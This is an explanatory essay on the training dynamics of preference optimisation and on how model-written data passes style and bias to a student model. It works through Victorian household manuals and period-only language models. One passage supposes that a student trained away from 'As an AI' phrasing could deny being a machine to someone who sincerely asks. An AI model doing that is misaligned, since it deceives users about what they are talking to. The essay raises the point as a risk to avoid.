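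Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained most were variants such as a lower-case "yes".

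In a larger test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse unsafe requests using pairs of its own answers. Both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. The training instead lowered the share of requests the model refused from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Answers the student would never write

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found another cause, which they call the squeezing effect. To make a word less likely, training lowers its score and raises every other word's score in proportion to that other word's current probability, so the student's most probable word gains most. The table shows the effect of one such step of size 1 against a rare word and, from the same starting point, against the most probable word.

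| Next word | Before | After a push against the rare word | After a push against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's favourite | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Another common word | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Word in the passage | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Rare word | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down the rare word lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises the favourite's by 0.10, and most of that gain comes from words that nobody rejected. The word in the passage loses more than a third of its probability. It would have gained if it had been the favourite, so a chosen answer to which the student assigns low probability can also lose probability. This example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen answer, which offsets some or all of the loss.

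When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small models, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell, and so did those of every rephrasing they tracked. But the total log-probability of the model's top-ranked words at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A student model that puts so much probability on its top-ranked words may begin to repeat phrases.

Either cause could affect training on the manuals. An answer copied from the passage with one mistake about soap closely resembles the passage, as "Never" resembles "No". The hairspray answer hardly resembles it, but after SFT on the manuals, the student would almost never write that answer. Razin and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers predicted displacement, while the amount of shared wording did not. Their measure of this similarity tended to be higher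 when the rejected answer was longer.

### The student's own samples

If squeezing comes from rejecting unlikely text, using the student's own answers as the rejected ones should help. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers this as the reason DPO on a model's own samples often beats DPO on answers from elsewhere. Pan and colleagues tested a mixture on an 8B student, replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the student. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and its mathematics score from 80.8 to 82.2, but its truthfulness score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% brought no further gain, and with poorer chosen answers the AlpacaEval 2 gain was only about 2 points.

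Drawing fresh samples from the student throughout training turns DPO into something close to SFT. Averaged over a model's own samples, the gradient of its log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

While the margins are small, all pairs have nearly equal weight, so the pushes away from the rejected samples cancel and only the push towards the chosen answers remains. Pan and colleagues compared this kind of DPO with further SFT on the same chosen answers. On AlpacaEval, DPO scored 37.6 and SFT 35.8 with one dataset, and 19.0 and 18.7 with another.

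Using the model's own samples doesn't fully protect against failure, though. The refusal experiment used them as both chosen and rejected answers and still failed badly, because the two answers were so often of the same kind. In the same paper, human-labelled pairs of answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. Yamamoto and Kawahara's DPO run also rejected the model's own answers, and it failed because most of those answers were right. For the manuals, the SFT student's answers are worth using as rejected answers where a judge or a person has confirmed that their advice is worse than the passage's.

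### Tests before training

The builder can train classifiers that see only part of each answer, beginning with length. Others might see only the layout, or only the spelling and scanning errors. Each receives the two answers to a question in random order and guesses which is the passage. As with the student's own data, all the questions for one passage stay in the same split. A classifier that sees every word will be nearly perfect on the manuals, which shows only that old and new prose differ, so the restricted ones are more useful. Invented results could look like this:

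| What the classifier sees | Correct guesses | After changes to the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 54% |
| Lists, bold type and paragraph breaks | 90% | 52% |
| Spelling and scanning errors | 72% | 57% |

If layout alone identifies the passage 90% of the time, the student can reach the same accuracy while ignoring the advice. The builder should also run the length classifier separately on each subject. These classifiers can't detect traits that leave no visible sign.

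Some clues can stay in the pairs. *DCRM* (2025) divides the differences within a pair into relevant ones, such as correctness, and irrelevant ones, such as sarcasm or tone. Scanning errors are always irrelevant, but the manuals' voice is relevant if DPO is supposed to strengthen it and irrelevant if SFT has already taught it well enough.

A small trial run can then measure what the student learns. For 2,000 questions, the builder has a model rewrite the weak answer to match the passage's style and length without changing the advice. One copy of the student trains on the original pairs and another on the rewritten ones. The builder then tests both copies on 200 held-out pairs in which only the advice differs, such as the passage and its copy with the mistake about soap. If the first copy ranks 99% of its training pairs correctly but only 56% of the advice pairs, while the second scores 80%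 and 71%, the first has mostly learned style.

The reverse test uses pairs that give the same advice in different styles. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call such pairs ties in *Selective Tie Learning*, and measure reliance on irrelevant features by the average squared margin on them. A student that ignored those features would have a margin of zero on every tie.

### What to watch during training

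A chart of the margin or the loss doesn't show whether the passages are gaining or losing probability, so the builder should plot $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ separately, on both training and held-out pairs. Each should be divided by the answer's length so that long passages don't dominate. A third line can track the answer that was most probable under the student before DPO.

A small fall in $\Delta_c$ may be harmless if the probability has gone to a paraphrase of the passage. If $\Delta_c$ falls steadily while the third line climbs, squeezing is likely. Neither measure assesses whether the answers that have become most likely are good advice, so someone should read the student's answers to the same 30 questions at every checkpoint.

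### Remedies and their costs

SFT on the passages before DPO makes the chosen answers more likely, but it doesn't prevent displacement. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), the chosen answers still lost probability when DPO followed SFT. Ren and Sutherland found that longer fine-tuning beforehand made the drop larger. For the manuals, a likely reason is that the more the student writes like a manual, the less probability it assigns to the weak model's prose. This is a reason to stop SFT when the loss on held-out passages levels off.

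Ren and Sutherland instead propose SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare. This weakened the squeezing effect in their tests. With the manuals, the student would first learn to recommend hairspray and then be trained not to, and some of the assistant prose could remain after DPO. Using the SFT student's own answers as the rejected ones serves the same purpose without that risk.

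Another remedy adds an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The added SFT term penalizes the student whenever the passage's probability falls. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers had the least similar internal representations raised refusals further. The SFT term takes little computation, but it adds a setting, $\lambda$, to tune and further trains the student to reproduce the passages, including their errors. Filtering at the same rate would leave 750 of the builder's 15,000 pairs.

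Matching length is easy. The weak model can write several answers, and a script can keep the one closest in length to the passage. Alternatively, the loss can divide each log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. Neither method is enough alone. Curci and colleagues used the divided loss throughout, and their single pairs still did badly. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's test, the length-corrected model's answers shrank to two words, such as "Answer: B", which would be useless for household advice.

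Scripts can remove other clues before training by correcting scanning errors in the passages and stripping bold type and lists from the weak answers. For clues that remain, the builder can add ties, which are pairs of equally good texts. A script can make a tie by copying a passage, changing its spelling or line breaks, and labelling each version as chosen half the time, so that training does not reward the student for favouring either. A tie has no effect if the student already scores both versions equally. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore recommends choosing the ties where the student's scores differ most, and this reduced reliance on irrelevant features as much as a larger set of random ties did.

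Reversing labels, as Yamamoto and Kawahara did, deals with style as a whole, but it requires a judge who can reliably identify correct rejected answers. It also raises the probability of the weak model's prose in the reversed pairs. The two groups balance exactly only at the first step, so a long run could damage the manual's voice.

Training for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate limits every kind of damage described here. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Yamamoto and Kawahara's DPO model ended almost 6 points below its best checkpoint. The drop was 1.4 points at half that rate and 0.3 points at a quarter of it. But training at the lowest rate produced no clear gain, since its best checkpoint scored 56.5%, compared with 56.2% before DPO.

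Weakening the push against rejected answers too much may also remove a benefit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that, later in training, this push helps DPO models outperform SFT models on unfamiliar tasks. The builder should compare each DPO setting with the SFT student on questions from subjects that the manuals barely cover. If no DPO setting gives better advice on these or familiar subjects, the SFT student is the one to keep.

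## Facts, style and opinions the generator adds to the data

Whether the builder keeps the student from SFT or the one from DPO, it has trained on text that models wrote. A careful reader could find some of what those models added by comparing the questions and answers with the passages. Etiquette shows this better than stains do, because rules about manners involve opinions. Take this invented passage:

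> A lady does not call on a gentleman, except on a matter of business. If she wishes to thank him for a kindness, she can write him a note, or her husband can leave a card on her behalf. The gentleman should return the call within the week.

### What a question adds

The generator could write either of these questions for the passage:

> A. How should I thank a gentleman who has done me a kindness?
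>
> B. In Victorian times, how could a woman thank a man if she wasn't free to visit him?

The passage answers both questions, so both would pass the earlier checks. But question B puts the rule in the past, names a period that the passage doesn't mention, and assumes that the rule took away a woman's freedom. That last assumption is a reasonable modern moral view, but it isn't in the manual.

The question is masked, so the student won't learn to write "wasn't free" itself. But if most of the etiquette questions resemble B, the student may state the old rules when someone asks about history and reply like an ordinary assistant when someone asks "Should I call on him?" Question B suits a builder who wants a guide to the period, while A suits one who wants a student that speaks from within it. The builder should specify in the prompt which kind to write, because otherwise it will depend on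 the generator's habits.

The generator also chooses which part of the passage to ask about. If it asks only about the position of women, the student gets no questions about the passage's advice on how soon to return a call. The SKIP option can bias the data further. A generator trained to avoid offensive material might skip passages on dismissing a housemaid or punishing a child, which would make the manuals seem less harsh than they are. The builder can compare the share of skipped passages across subjects and read the skipped ones where that share is high.

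### What rewritten and rejected answers add

If the builder had let a model rewrite the passage, the chosen answer might begin, "In Victorian society, women were expected not to visit men alone, which may seem outdated today." The student would then learn to write period labels and apologies like these, and would also learn any facts the rewriter invented.

A rejected answer has the opposite effect. The weak model might answer question A like this:

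> You can thank him in person, send a text or give him a small gift. Women can visit anyone they like, so you can do whatever feels comfortable.

DPO trains the student away from this whole reply, including the statement that women can visit anyone they like. If thousands of the weak model's answers reflect modern views of women and servants and the passages don't, the student could become stricter than the manuals. To avoid this, a builder can use the passages on such subjects for SFT only.

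### How closely students copy style

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) measured how much of a teacher model's style a student model takes on. They had more than 50 open models answer the same questions, which people had originally typed into ChatGPT. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one teacher's answers at a time. The table gives formatting counts for replies to 80 test prompts from MT-Bench.

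| Model | Bold phrases | Bulleted lists | Third-level headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, a teacher | 741 | 230 | 135 |
| Its student | 808 | 260 | 149 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a teacher | 406 | 116 | 22 |
| Its student | 331 | 109 | 32 |

Each student formats its replies much like its own teacher, although both started from the same base model. Knowledge varied far less with the teacher than style did. The students of six teachers scored between 13 and 41 on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the replies, but all scored between 29% and 33% on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with fixed answers. Feuer and Hegde compared the Qwen and Llama teachers on six benchmarks, and the stronger teacher produced the stronger student on only half of them. That is no better than chance, though six comparisons of one pair of teachers are weak evidence.

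Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had found a similar split in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when they tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. Before tuning, a LLaMA model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After tuning on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. Crowd workers mistook the confident, well-organised style for accuracy and rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's answers or better. But the 13B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15.

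### Why builders often want inheritance

Gudibande and colleagues also reported an exception. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same 13B model's score from 20 to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. Some of that gain may come from learning to give short answers, because the test counts only exact matches. Still, the result suggests that a student model can learn a narrow ability from data focused on it.

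Gudibande and colleagues argued that matching ChatGPT's broad ability by imitation would take an enormous and much more varied dataset. Others have since built such datasets, and later work has largely overturned the paper's pessimism. Lambert puts OpenThoughts 3, a public set of model-written reasoning from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens, over 60 times the size of the largest set Gudibande and colleagues used. He says that model-written answers have mostly replaced human ones in SFT, and that leading models now have to be trained on them to stay competitive.

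In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. Lambert lists Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained this way.

The 2023 finding still applies to small, general datasets. The manuals yield a small dataset of fifteen thousand answers, each about a hundred words long, or roughly two million tokens in total. The student will probably learn the answers' style quickly and gain little new ability, which suits this builder. If a model rewrote the answers, the student would learn that model's style just as quickly.

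A builder can also choose which traits the student inherits. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) sampled several answers from one or more models and kept those with a desired property. Depending on the property, students trained on the kept answers wrote answers up to 116% longer, used up to 43% more varied vocabulary, or produced up to 40% less toxic text. The same approach could work for questions. The generator could write five for each passage, and a script could keep the one with the least common wording.

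### Bias as the model-written share grows

Model-written text may do harm only above a certain share of the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested shares of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. For the gender tests, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write short professional biographies from prompts designed to bring in stereotypes. They mixed these with human-written biographies and trained the same model on the mixture.

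The trained model then had to identify people's professions from their biographies. At every share tested above zero, it became more accurate for men and less accurate for women. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the men's rose more.

In tests on culture, a 10 or 20% share of biased data tended to improve detection of general hate speech and similar material, but even small shares worsened performance on tasks closer to the bias, such as detecting misogyny.

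The direction of the bias also depended on the model, so a builder can't assume that every generator passes on the familiar stereotypes. When Li, Chen and colleagues repeated the gender tests with GPT-4o-mini and replaced half of 89,600 biographies, the recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. They suspect that fairness training by GPT-4o-mini's developers caused the reversal.

Most of the prompts asked for bias, so the results don't show how much an ordinary prompt adds. The closest test used a prompt that didn't mention gender. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineer, and this data led to the largest disparities in the hiring test. The generator for the manuals has similar freedom when it invents an asker's situation. The builder should count how many of the 5,500 short accounts come from wives, husbands, servants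 or employers, and prompt the generator for other kinds of asker if one kind dominates.

Other work disagrees about how serious the problem is. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) kept the dataset size fixed and replaced more and more human data with model-written data. Performance declined gradually on two tasks and with three student models, even where the replacements made the data more diverse. The paper attributes the decline to a growing mismatch between the model-written and real data.

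*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) studies a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A model can take a shortcut by answering yes whenever the sentences share many words, and the model-written examples made this shortcut more reliable. The paper still concludes that training on them would probably not cause significant problems, and that a generator's broad knowledge can even correct some biases.

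### Models that give another model's name

A model sometimes shows a trace of another model by giving that model's name as its own. When the researcher Lucas Beyer asked DeepSeek-V3 what it was in December 2024, it said it was ChatGPT in 5 of 8 replies, according to Neowin's *deepseek v3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be chatgpt*. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found such confusion in about a quarter of 27 models, including Google's Gemini-Pro, which said in Chinese that it was Baidu's model Wenxin.

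The problem persists in newer models. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a more recent survey, used Claude to put 32 prompts such as "Who are you?" to each of 102 models. By its main count, 38 models gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its replies and Kimi K2.5, which tended to introduce itself as Claude, in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in English, but in Chinese it called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another.

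Training on another model's answers could produce these errors, and Anthropic has accused the makers of DeepSeek and Kimi of large-scale distillation from Claude. But a wrong name doesn't prove that a model was trained this way, because the web is full of ChatGPT's replies and articles about it, and the model may have learned from them that assistants are usually called ChatGPT. A reader commented on the survey that models trained on text from before 2022, with no name in their fine-tuning data, sometimes call themselves Siri or Alexa.

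Li, Zhuang and colleagues rule out copying because the outputs of models that misidentify themselves differ a good deal from those of the models they name. This is good evidence that the models aren't renamed copies of ChatGPT, but they could still have been trained on some of ChatGPT's answers along with much other data.

The manuals contain no model names, so a student asked who made it will answer from its pretraining. Worse, if many of the weak model's answers contain "As an AI", DPO makes the student less likely to use that phrase, and the student might then deny being a machine to someone who sincerely asks. A script should remove such phrases from the rejected answers, and a person can write a few dozen examples in which the student says truthfully what it is.

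### How similar different models' answers are

Using several generators helps only if they differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. For answers from a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. The researchers warn that combining models may therefore add little diversity.

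Those numbers are less striking against a better baseline. The original paper compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. For "Write a metaphor involving time", one answer might describe time as a river and the other as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

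Models' answers clearly concentrate on single ideas to some extent. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study shows how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but discarded the responses because they suspected models had written most of them.

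### Most of the evidence concerns answers

The manuals' SFT data pairs model-written questions with human-written answers, the reverse of *WILDCHAT-50M* and *Artificial Hivemind*. Gudibande and colleagues' 6,000 factual examples had model-written questions, but the answers also came from a model, ChatGPT, so the effect of the questions can't be isolated. Nguyen and colleagues isolated that effect by comparing human and backtranslated questions, but they measured general quality, not opinions.

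Opinions in a question probably affect the student less than opinions in an answer, because the student never practises writing the question. The builder can measure the effect by training one copy of the student on questions like A and another on questions like B, with the same passages in the same order. Both copies then answer 50 plainly worded etiquette questions written by people. If the second copy more often places the rules in the past or apologises for them, it has picked up the framing of its training questions.

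### Mixing generators, varying prompts and keeping passages verbatim

Two studies of mixing models measured different outcomes and got different results. Feuer and Hegde trained students on a blend of two teachers' answers and found no overall benefit, since the average benchmark score fell between those of the students with one teacher. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured variety and found an improvement. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly's human-written questions with answers from one model, from four models or from people. They then measured the perplexity of each student's output, meaning how hard it is for the original Llama to predict. Perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1.

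| Source of the training answers | Perplexity of the student's output |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 |
| One model | 1.26 |
| Four models | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |

Schaffelder and Gatt found that training on four models' answers prevented the slight loss of variety that came from training on one model's, and the student also predicted unseen human text better. However, the single source was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as the student, so some of the improvement may come from using any other model's text rather than from mixing several. Human answers increased variety far more than the mixture did.

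For the manuals, using several generators should reduce the effect of each model's quirks on the data. It won't remove the traits the models share, which for most current models probably include modern attitudes toward servants and unmarried women.

Varying the prompt changes wording more reliably than it changes ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first with a plain prompt and then with five others, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied. With the strongest prompts, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

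A general request for variety may therefore produce many wordings of question B. Specifying the asker's attitude in the prompt is more direct. The builder could have the generator write half of the etiquette questions as someone who accepts the rule and wants to follow it, a quarter as someone puzzled by it and a quarter as someone who objects to it. The passage must still answer every question.

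Keeping the passages verbatim limits contamination the most, because it keeps the generator's prose out of the text that the student learns to write. Chakrabarty and colleagues' author-tuned model was trained on human excerpts, and a detector rarely flagged its output as machine-written. Verbatim passages don't correct a slanted question, a biased choice of passages or a rejected answer from which the student learns the wrong lesson. They also preserve the manuals' opinions, so a student that has learned the calling rule perfectly will generate advice that a woman should let her husband leave the card.

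## Models trained only on historical text as a test of contamination

If the student gave the opposite advice and told a woman to visit the gentleman whenever she liked, the builder couldn't tell where it had learned this. The idea might have come from the generator's questions or from the billions of words of modern text that the student's base model was pretrained on. Using a model pretrained only on old text rules out the second explanation. If that model's corpus stops in 1899 and it recommends penicillin, either later text was included in the corpus by mistake or a modern model supplied the idea.

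Several groups have trained models only on historical text, mostly to study the past. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern language model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who can't forget the war that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, so they train on text from before a cutoff date. All these groups ran into the same difficulty as the builder of the household student. Old books contain plenty of answers but very few conversations with an assistant, so the groups had to get the conversations elsewhere.

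### Where each project got its conversations

Trip Venturella pretrained Mr. Chatterbox, a small 340-million-parameter model, on 28,035 British books from 1837 to 1899. *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (Willison, 2026) reports that Venturella first tried to teach it conversation with plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they contained too few exchanges. He then tried dialogue extracted from the books, which gave poor results, and finally used conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The chatbot's page, *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, describes it as "not a modern AI putting on an accent". That is true of its pretraining, but it learned to reply from examples written by modern models.

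*Mr. Chatterbox (340M)*, a course project that repeated the work with Claude Haiku's conversations, measured how much fine-tuning can change a model's voice. A model scored each version's replies to 25 prompts. The released version answered the question in 19 replies and kept to a nineteenth-century register in 23. A version with a further stage of fine-tuning answered in 21 but kept the register in only 4. After the project corrected a fault in the learning rate, 24 replies kept the register, but only 16 answered the question. The exact figures mean little with so few prompts, but the fall from 23 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance. The register's recovery suggests that the strength of the training mattered as well as the text.

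GPT-1900, by Michael Hla, is a 3.29-billion-parameter model pretrained on text from before 1900. A modern model wrote the answers used to fine-tune it, with no limit on vocabulary.

The makers of talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, used far less modern text at the start. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe pretraining it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and then fine-tuning it in three stages:

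1. They made pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and ran SFT on them.
2. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document and had talkie answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and DPO trained talkie on those judgements, with fresh answers throughout.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, kept the better ones, and ran SFT again.

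The first stage resembles the procedure for the household manuals and uses the same kinds of book. Claude wrote the user's turns in the last stage, so if the loss counted only talkie's turns, as is usual, talkie was not trained to produce Claude's sentences. Claude still influenced what talkie talked about and which of its replies were kept.

Göttlich and colleagues write that they pretrained and fine-tuned their model, Ranke-4B, in several versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, each only on text from before its cutoff. They don't explain in their post who or what wrote the fine-tuning questions, and they refer readers to a public repository that would "soon" outline the full pipeline. A model tuned with no modern help would be the best control for all the others, but their description is too short to show that Ranke-4B is one.

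| Model | Source of the answers | Other help from modern models |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | The same models wrote the questions |
| GPT-1900 | A modern model, writing freely | Not compared here |
| talkie | Old reference works, then talkie itself | Claude judged answers and joined the chats |
| TypewriterLM | Old passages, under a vocabulary rule | Claude wrote 1,000 questions, and judges selected pairs |
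| Ranke-4B | Text from before the cutoff, by its makers' account | Not described in their post |

### The lexical grounding rule

TypewriterLM, released in June 2026, has the strictest documented rule for keeping modern language out of the answers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues pretrained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, most of it books from Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

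They argue that removing modern facts from fine-tuning data isn't enough, because modern habits of language remain. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), on models for financial research, takes the less strict approach. It uses gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to remove examples containing facts that could become outdated, such as who is president, but keeps ordinary modern instructions. That may be enough to test whether a model can forecast share prices without hindsight, but a student model trained on Victorian text would still end up writing like a modern assistant.

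The rule for TypewriterLM, called lexical grounding, works on words. Let $V(p)$ be the set of words in a source passage $p$, and let $A$ be a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". A program accepts an answer $y$ only if

$$\text{every word of } y \text{ is in } V(p) \cup A$$

Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program, called a verifier, allows small differences due to inflection or scanning errors, such as a word split across two pages, but the repaired word must still derive from the passage.

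For example, the source could be this sentence from the ink passage: "If the ink has dried, you can rub it with lemon juice and a little salt and set it in the sun."

| Possible answer | Words not in the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rub the dried ink with lemon juice and a little salt, and set it in the sun. | None | Accepted |
| Apply lemon juice and salt, and leave it in the sun for 10 minutes. | apply, leave, 10, minutes | Rejected |
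| You can rub the lemon with ink and set it in the sun. | None | Accepted |

The word "for" is also missing from the source, but a list of function words would normally include it. The verifier checks vocabulary but not meaning, so it rejects the second answer, which is sensible advice in a modern assistant's words, and accepts the third, which is nonsense. A separate check is needed to catch nonsense.

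Limiting answers to the words of one passage catches more anachronisms than limiting them to words that existed at the time. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares an 1888 medical textbook, which names the "real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model's sentence about its "primary driver". Both words of the modern phrase existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960, and it avoids the older claim that there is a single cause. A check against a dictionary of Victorian English would accept the phrase, while the verifier would reject it unless "driver" occurred in the passage.

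The household passages satisfy the rule because the builder keeps them verbatim. The verifier is still useful when a model repairs scanning errors or shortens a long entry, since a script can list every word the model introduced.

### From 1,000 questions to 287,860

Luo and colleagues wrote the answers before the instructions. They generated candidate answers under the rule, had a language model rank them by quality and by whether they made sense on their own, and kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction for each answer, and people checked the results for anachronisms. Another version of the set adds 30 longer dialogues. Half come from catechisms and literary exchanges by writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and half from debates in the British Parliament, which use the speakers' exact words as the assistant's turns.

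A thousand pairs is a small training set, but having Claude write hundreds of thousands more questions would have added much more of its phrasing to the data. Luo and colleagues therefore used the 1,000 pairs to train the historical base model, which had seen almost no modern text, to write questions from answers, like the backward model in instruction backtranslation. They used it to write questions for a large collection of grounded answers, and 287,860 pairs remained after a judge model removed the incoherent ones.

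The design greatly reduces modern text but doesn't eliminate modern influence. All the question-writer's examples came from Claude, so it may have learned Claude's idea of what a person would ask about a passage and repeated that idea in older words. The judges also chose which pairs to keep, and such selection can pass on a judge's traits. Luo and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same answers paired with human-written questions, which would have shown how much of Claude's influence remained.

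### Recall of events before and after the cutoff

To test the models for information from after their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues built History-Event, a set of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. For the recall test, they removed descriptions that mentioned a year, then kept the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and explain. Each historical model had to identify each event and give its date.

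Gemini also marked the answers. The strict criterion requires the right year and some correct information beyond the description in the question. The relaxed criterion doesn't require the year. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff shows knowledge, while a correct answer about a later event suggests that later text leaked into the training data.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, relaxed | Later events recalled |
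|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, fine-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% | about 9 of 1,025 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 pairs | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% | about 7 of 1,168 |
| TypewriterLM, smaller set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.3% | 3 or 4 of 1,168 |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 2 or 3 of 1,246 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1 of 1,252 |

The last column converts the paper's percentages to counts, which are too small to rank the models. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 0.5% to 1.7% for talkie and 0.3% to 1.2% for the larger TypewriterLM set, so they mostly overlap. Some of the nine answers could also be lucky guesses, because the question describes the event and the relaxed criterion requires only one further correct detail. Under the strict criterion, TypewriterLM recalled one later event and talkie recalled none.

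Fine-tuning raised talkie's relaxed count of later events from about three to nine, but it also raised the model's recall of earlier events from 8.8% to 53.3%. A base model often fails to answer the question at all, so fine-tuning may have revealed knowledge of later events that talkie already had from pretraining, rather than added new knowledge from Claude.

A low leakage score can also mean that a model knows very little. Mr. Chatterbox learned to converse only from text written by modern models and has the lowest leakage in the table, but it recalled only one of 492 earlier events under the strict criterion. A conversation about dinner manners that Claude Haiku wrote in a Victorian voice is also unlikely to mention later events such as the Marshall Plan, so the test barely measures the kind of modern influence that Mr. Chatterbox is most likely to have.

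### Misdated volumes and modern transcription

Luo and colleagues looked for the sources of three leaks and found likely ones for two, both in the pretraining corpus. One leak in TypewriterLM was about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and a passage on it appears in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. A leak in an earlier version of the model was about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789, mentions the act. The library's main date for a series or journal can be the year of its first volume, so volumes published much later passed the filter. Luo and colleagues haven't traced the third leak, which was about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

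A builder can avoid this error by dating each issue separately. In *Pre-1900 Corpus*, the collection used to train GPT-1900, an item from a Montana newspaper is dated 1891, although the newspaper ran from 1886 to 1946. The builder should also check the date of each manual's edition, because a household book first published in 1861 may survive only in a revised edition from the 1920s.

Old pages with correct dates can still contain modern additions, such as a later editor's introduction or footnotes. Transcription can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues found that modern vision-language models read old pages more accurately than conventional scanning software but tended to insert modern facts. In their tests, training on the conventional software's raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%.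 A vision model used to transcribe the manuals can add modern facts to the chosen answers before any questions are written, so the builder should compare a sample of the transcriptions with the page images.

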